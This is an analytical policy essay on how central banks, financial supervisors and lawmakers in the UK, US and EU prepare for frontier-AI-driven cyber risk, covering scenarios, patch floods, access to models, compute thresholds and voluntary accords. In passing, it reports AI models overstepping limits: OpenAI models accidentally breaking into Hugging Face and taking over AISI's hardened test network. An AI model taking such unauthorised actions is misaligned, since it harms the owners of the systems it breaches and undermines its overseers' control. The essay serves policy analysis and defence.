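The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole British financial system, used three scenarios for AI and hacking. The Bank's governor described them to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee on 9 July in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (Bailey, 2026). Whether attackers or defenders gain depends on how fast firms find and fix their flaws, whether the next improvements in AI help attackers or defenders more, and how soon criminals get frontier models. The risk varied between the scenarios, but in all of them AI could greatly increase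 the number of flaws that firms have to assess and repair. A bank can prepare for that increase without predicting what the next model will be like. Bailey also told firms not to assume that the change in risk was "static from here on".

The US Federal Reserve described similar work in November. Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, reports that its staff had begun using economic models to generate scenarios. Warsh, the Fed's chairman, outlined possibilities ranging from a productivity boom that workers share in to mass unemployment, a slump caused by disappointing returns on AI, and attacks on critical infrastructure. He called the scenarios illustrative and said the most accurate one was probably one the staff had not drawn up.

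Warsh's remark shows the main weakness of the method. Bailey's July letter is about flaws in software and doesn't mention encryption. Five months later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on. No ordinary software update would fix these weaknesses.

A scenario changes nothing until somebody turns it into a test or a requirement. According to UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association, the Bank of England is considering adding AI scenarios to CBEST and STAR-FS, two schemes in which testers attack a financial firm the way real hackers would. The scenarios would focus on several firms failing at once and having less time to respond.

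### Strengthening defences in advance

Some defences work whatever tool the attacker uses, so governments and supervisors can justify them without predicting the next model. These defences also suit the powers supervisors have. The Bank of England can press a bank to repair its systems faster, but it can't tell Anthropic or Z.ai what to release.

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure that banks knew about the risks from Mythos "and potential similar models", so they were already planning for more than one. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported that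 new models had increased banks' fears of an outage that would stop them sending money.

On 15 May the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority issued a joint statement telling firms to plan for the risks from new models. They judged that current models were already better at hacking than a trained professional, as well as faster and cheaper (Insurance Journal, *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The statement covers senior managers' duties, the repair of vulnerabilities, supplier risks, and recovery after an attack.

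In June, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" (ESRB, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026). The European Central Bank had told the largest banks to write a plan of concrete measures by 31 October, according to the ESRB's formal warning (*Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board*, 2026). The EU's supervisors for banking, insurance and markets also jointly called for strong security and rapid incident response (European Supervisory Authorities, *ESA Statement on frontier AI models*, 2026).

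Intelligence agencies were the most explicit about acting on a forecast. The Five Eyes, an alliance of American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies, predicted that AI models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within "months, not years", according to bb.lv's *AI Cyber Threat Expected in Months, Not Years, Warns Western Intelligence* (2026). But most of their advice to leaders, such as getting basic security right and giving security chiefs real authority and money, would have been sound without any forecast.

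### Preparing for a wave of software fixes

If AI finds many more flaws, software companies will issue many more updates. Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, warned organisations to prepare for this because those that can't patch fast enough face greater operational risks. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) connects that warning with later advice to the world's finance ministers.

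Banks normally test an update before installing it, because a faulty update can stop payments just as a hacker can. The ESRB points out that researchers have usually given a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and that this worked while serious discoveries were rare. If many critical updates arrive together, a bank may have to choose between leaving flaws unfixed and testing less.

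Installing many updates quickly carries its own risk. If one update in a thousand causes an outage, a bank that installs 50 a month has about a 5% chance of at least one outage that month. With 500 updates, the chance is 39%. If the bank also skips tests to keep up and the failure rate triples, the chance rises to 78%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate Bailey's warning that the flood of repairs could create systemic risk even if nobody attacked.

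Telling every firm to patch faster could backfire. The advice suits an office laptop or web server, which a bank can quickly restore if an update goes wrong. For the system that settles payments between banks, being able to undo a faulty update is as important as installing updates.

### The Financial Stability Board's letter to the G20

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies created after the 2008 crisis, coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Bailey chairs it and also runs the Bank of England. In a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors dated 28 August, he called AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern that frontier models raise for finance, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*.

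The passages quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026) ask financial firms, the operators of payment and settlement systems, and their technology suppliers to do four things:

- improve how they find, rank and repair vulnerabilities;
- strengthen their ability to respond to an attack and recover from it;
- prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies";
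- be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal".

Restoring from bare metal means starting with empty machines and reinstalling the operating system, the programs and the data from clean copies. A bank that can do this doesn't need to find every change an intruder made. It can recover from an attack by a model nobody foresaw, as long as the intruder couldn't reach the copies.

Bailey had raised the same idea in July, when the Bank of England was considering whether to expect such rebuilds for the most important British systems. Another option was a "stand-in facility", a separate system that would provide a minimum service while the main one was down. A bank customer might then be able to pay for food and rent but not apply for a mortgage.

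Bailey also asked governments to support the safe release of models "as a priority", according to FSB (2026). Of the letter's requests, this is the one bank supervisors are least able to carry out, because they don't regulate AI developers. The FSB can't compel anyone either, and it said in its announcement that it was still looking at what steps it could take within its mandate.

The FSB's next product was narrower. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that in October the FSB finished a set of sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. One of the twelve practices in the June draft covered cyber risk and drew on early lessons from frontier models. *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* (RegTech Analyst, 2026) quotes Ho Hern Shin of Singapore's central bank, who led the work, as saying the practices were meant to help firms adopt AI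 responsibly as the technology changes. A bank can follow all of them and still be breached by an attacker using a model the bank never adopted.

### Early access and testing

When a developer shares a model before general release, the recipients can prepare using the model itself. Government testers, such as AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, measure what it does. Selected companies can search their own systems for vulnerabilities before attackers have anything similar, as banks such as JPMorganChase did through Project Glasswing.

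*Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports that by early July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to submit models to CAISI for review, and Meta was under pressure to join. The government's role had already grown beyond testing. On 26 June, OpenAI received government clearance for a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that working with the government fitted the company's strategy but that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

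During the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, an American official suggested that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The rule is easy to understand but would become outdated quickly, because every new frontier model will soon be more capable than a model from the spring of 2026. It also couldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Mythos 5.

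Testing also depends on trust. Fortune reported a warning that the June order might make AI labs less open with the government about future models. A company that expects to lose its product if it shares a worrying result has a reason to share less, or to look less hard for problems. Even a willing company can give testers an early checkpoint rather than the final model, as happened in AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview.

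*The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC report, confirmed that Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director in July, three months after the administration picked him. Changing directors this often would make it harder for the agency to judge a new model every few months.

### Who was left out

The Federal Reserve helped warn banks about Mythos Preview in April, then went at least three months without access to it. CNBC reported that the Fed was still trying to get access on 15 July, when Warsh told the Senate, "We are not the deciders as to who has access". He was asking for access to a range of new models for the Fed and other institutions. By then, Anthropic had added more than 150 organisations in 15 countries to Glasswing. Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic's Mythos model* reported that the Treasury also had to ask for access, while Anthropic was in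 a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its technology. It is unknown whether that dispute delayed the Fed's access.

Smaller banks and other countries had similar complaints. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said on 1 May that banks of all sizes were worried about access. At the end of May, British banks still had no arrangement to use the model, according to Bailey. In July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) listed "differing access" to AI among the causes of higher cyber risk.

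The ESRB made the fullest case for wider access. Most leading developers are outside the EU, so European banks depend on decisions by American companies and officials. Smaller firms also struggle because much of the cost of defence doesn't depend on a firm's size, and specialists are scarce. A weak firm can endanger strong ones connected to it. The ESRB therefore asked for timely access to new models for the EU and its member states, and warned that limiting access to some kinds of institution or some countries would split the EU's single financial market.

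There are good reasons to restrict access. Bailey, whose own banks were waiting for it, accepted that some restriction was an important part of managing the risk. Each additional user adds an account that a criminal could steal or an employee could misuse. Separate national schemes could also cause problems. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* warns that developers might have to go through several inconsistent access and testing procedures, which would delay tools that defenders need.

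Exclusion probably hurt the Fed less than the headlines implied. GPT-5.5 was generally available from April, and Mythos Preview's advantage was larger at building exploits than at finding flaws. A central bank could have started searching its code for flaws with the models it could get, as Bailey advised British firms to do. By late August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Anthropic judged comparable to Mythos Preview. The Fed missed a few months of better searching, and the same dispute can start again with each new model.

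### Rules triggered by a threshold

Lawmakers can write rules for models that do not exist yet by choosing a measurable feature that brings a model under the law. The EU's AI Act uses training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, as the Act defines the term, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

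Compute is a useful trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's hacking skill until the model exists. Under Article 52 of the Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, so a planned training run can bring a future model under the law.

The drawback of a compute threshold is that developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability. DeepSeek's R1, one of the most capable open-weight models of its time, equalled OpenAI's o1 in January 2025. Its base model, V3, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training compute is usually estimated as six times the product of these numbers, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or about a third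 of the European threshold.

The Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission considers factors such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. It can also change the threshold. But somebody has to notice a model before the Commission can designate it, and designation can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The Commission's guidelines leave another gap, since a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Much of the progress in 2026 came from extra training on existing base models, and some of that training could fall below the limit.

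### What the EU's Code of Practice makes developers forecast

Developers can show compliance with the AI Act by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires each company to define levels of risk, called tiers, and say what safeguards it will need at each one. The company must also estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

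A company whose best model can find flaws but not exploit them might, for example, estimate a 50% chance of reaching the exploit-building tier within nine months. Under the Code, the company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may use surveys and forecasts that it has produced with other developers.

These forecasts are more useful to planners than a general warning that stronger models are coming, because they attach a date to a particular danger. However, each company chooses its own tiers, and the Code sets no standard of accuracy, so a company can meet the wording with a range so wide that it is of little use to officials. The forecasts also cover only the developer's own models, and the next dangerous one may come from a company that never signed. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and no leading Chinese developer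 was among the first signatories.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | More than 10²⁵ calculations | More than 10²⁶; the strictest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million |
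| Models below the trigger | The Commission can designate them | Officials can only recommend changes to the definitions |
| Duty to forecast | Signatories of the Code estimate when they will pass their highest risk tier | None |
| Models not yet released | Developers notify once they know training will cross the threshold | Large developers regularly send the state summaries of risks from internal use |

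California's rule on internal use covers activity that someone watching only public releases would miss, such as the accidental break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models. A quarterly summary, the law's default, wouldn't prevent such an accident, but officials could learn from it what a company's unreleased models can do. The EU's advantage is that its rules can cover an efficient model that stays under the trigger.

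### Voluntary and international commitments

Governments can get promises from developers faster than they can pass laws. On 29 September, the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI.

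The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The auditors will start work up to a month before they have a common standard to audit against. Still, firm dates make the Accord easier to check than most voluntary promises. Its larger weakness is that it does not include Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek, which made the year's strongest open-weight models.

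On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Because China and the United States are both G20 members, an agreement there could cover nearly all the leading developers. It would also need the consent of governments that disagree about much else, and agreements of that kind are usually vaguely worded.

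Burnham indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order would spare developers British rules that might soon conflict with the international ones, but a delay at the G20 could also delay the British law.

### Were these processes fast enough?

After the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, officials warned people well before open-weight models caught up with it. Most deadlines for acting on the warnings fell after those models had caught up.

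| Step | Date | Months after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| US officials meet bank chiefs | 7 April 2026 | 0 |
| UK joint statement | 15 May 2026 | 1.2 |
| ESRB adopts its warning | 25 June 2026 | 2.6 |
| **Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights** | About 28 August 2026 | 4.7 |
| FSB publishes Bailey's letter | 31 August 2026 | 4.8 |
| Companies sign the White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | 5.7 |
| FSB has finished its sound practices | 12 October 2026 | 6.2 |
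| Large EU banks' action plans due | 31 October 2026 | 6.8 |
| Accord's deadline for hiring auditors | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 |
| Accord's deadline for minimum standards | 31 January 2027 | 9.8 |

Bailey signed his letter at about the time GLM-5.3 became available to download. The European banks' plans were due two months later, and carrying them out would take longer. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers of hardware and software to handle vulnerabilities in their products, does not apply in full until December 2027. If open-weight models keep catching up at the 2026 rate, they will have matched at least two more generations of closed models by then.

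Many authorities had started earlier, so the comparison is a little unfair to them. British banks already had to plan for severe disruption, and the May statement explained what frontier AI meant for those duties, so it took five weeks, whereas a new law would have taken years. Standing powers of this kind seem the best way to deal with a series of models, because officials can expect more of firms without starting again.

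How often they review those expectations also matters. The ESRB promised to reassess frontier AI every quarter, which gives it at least one review within each four- to seven-month lag. The EU's Code requires developers to reassess their safety frameworks only once a year unless something important changes, so an ability could appear in a closed model and spread to open-weight ones between two reviews.

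### Acting on a forecast or waiting for evidence

The warning time is the period between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and the first model with that ability that anyone can download. If officials can put a defence in place within that time, they can wait until a closed model demonstrates the ability. If the defence takes longer, they have to act on a forecast and start before the demonstration, early enough to make up the difference.

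Installing an urgent update takes hours or days, so it can wait until there is evidence that it is needed. A stand-in payment system might take 18 months to build. With a warning time of five months, work on it would have to begin 13 months before the first dangerous model appeared. For Mythos Preview, work would have had to begin in March 2025, when no model had yet come close to completing an attack on a simulated company network.

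The forecast doesn't have to be very certain to justify such a project. If the stand-in system costs £100 million and would prevent a loss of £2 billion, it's worth building if there is more than a 5% chance that the country will need it. If the dangerous model arrives a year later than forecast, the main loss is a year's interest on the £100 million, or £5 million at 5%. The system would also be useful after a fire, a faulty update or an attack by people without AI.

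Restrictions on releasing or using a model burden customers and developers every month, and have little value if the feared attacks never come. Past alarms give some reason for caution about imposing them. Nine months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of the misuse it had feared. No attack since April has spread from bank to bank. The record of underestimated benchmark scores doesn't settle whether restrictions are worthwhile, because forecasting an ability is easier than forecasting what criminals will do with it.

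Waiting is an equally serious problem because the evidence can be the disaster itself. In July, Bailey listed several reasons for calm, including that powerful models were expensive, restricted and unproven against well-defended targets, but he warned that none of these limits would necessarily last. GLM-5.3 ended the restriction within two months, and by December two of OpenAI's models had taken over AISI's hardened test network.

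Officials could reduce the conflict by deciding in advance what evidence will trigger which measure. A supervisor might announce that once any open-weight model takes over AISI's Zero Energy network, banks will have 30 days to cut their oldest systems off from the internet. Banks would know what to prepare for, and nobody would bear the cost of the measure until the evidence came in. The approach fails if the first group to have a model with this ability keeps it secret, so it suits measures against widely available models better than measures against a hostile state.

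The case for acting on forecasts is strong for preparation that helps in most scenarios, but much weaker for restrictions. Two objections add to the doubt about restrictions.

**Restrictions can concentrate power.** When a developer and a government decide who gets a model first, they give the chosen companies an advantage over competitors. Thomas Vartanian, who runs a centre on financial technology and security, told Kutler and Weldon that banks will have to work out whether their legal duty to take sufficient care now requires a tool like Mythos. If it does, banks could be legally required to buy a product that only one or two companies sell and that those companies can refuse to supply. The power to approve releases also gives officials leverage over firms they dislike. Open-weight models limit this concentration because an excluded bank has to wait only a few months for something similar,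 but they also give criminals the same ability.

**Rules written for one hazard can fail to cover the next.** California counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk when a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack by a gang that directs a model closely might therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. Neither the ESRB's warning nor Bailey's July letter mentions encryption. The EU's Code is better suited to unforeseen hazards because it requires developers to look for other risks besides the four they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation.

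A broad duty to look for other risks is harder to enforce than a specific one, because a company can always say that it looked and found nothing. A more practical option for financial supervisors is to require work that helps against several hazards at once. For example, a bank that keeps a complete list of the software and encryption it uses can find what it needs to replace, whether the next model breaks a payment program or a cipher.
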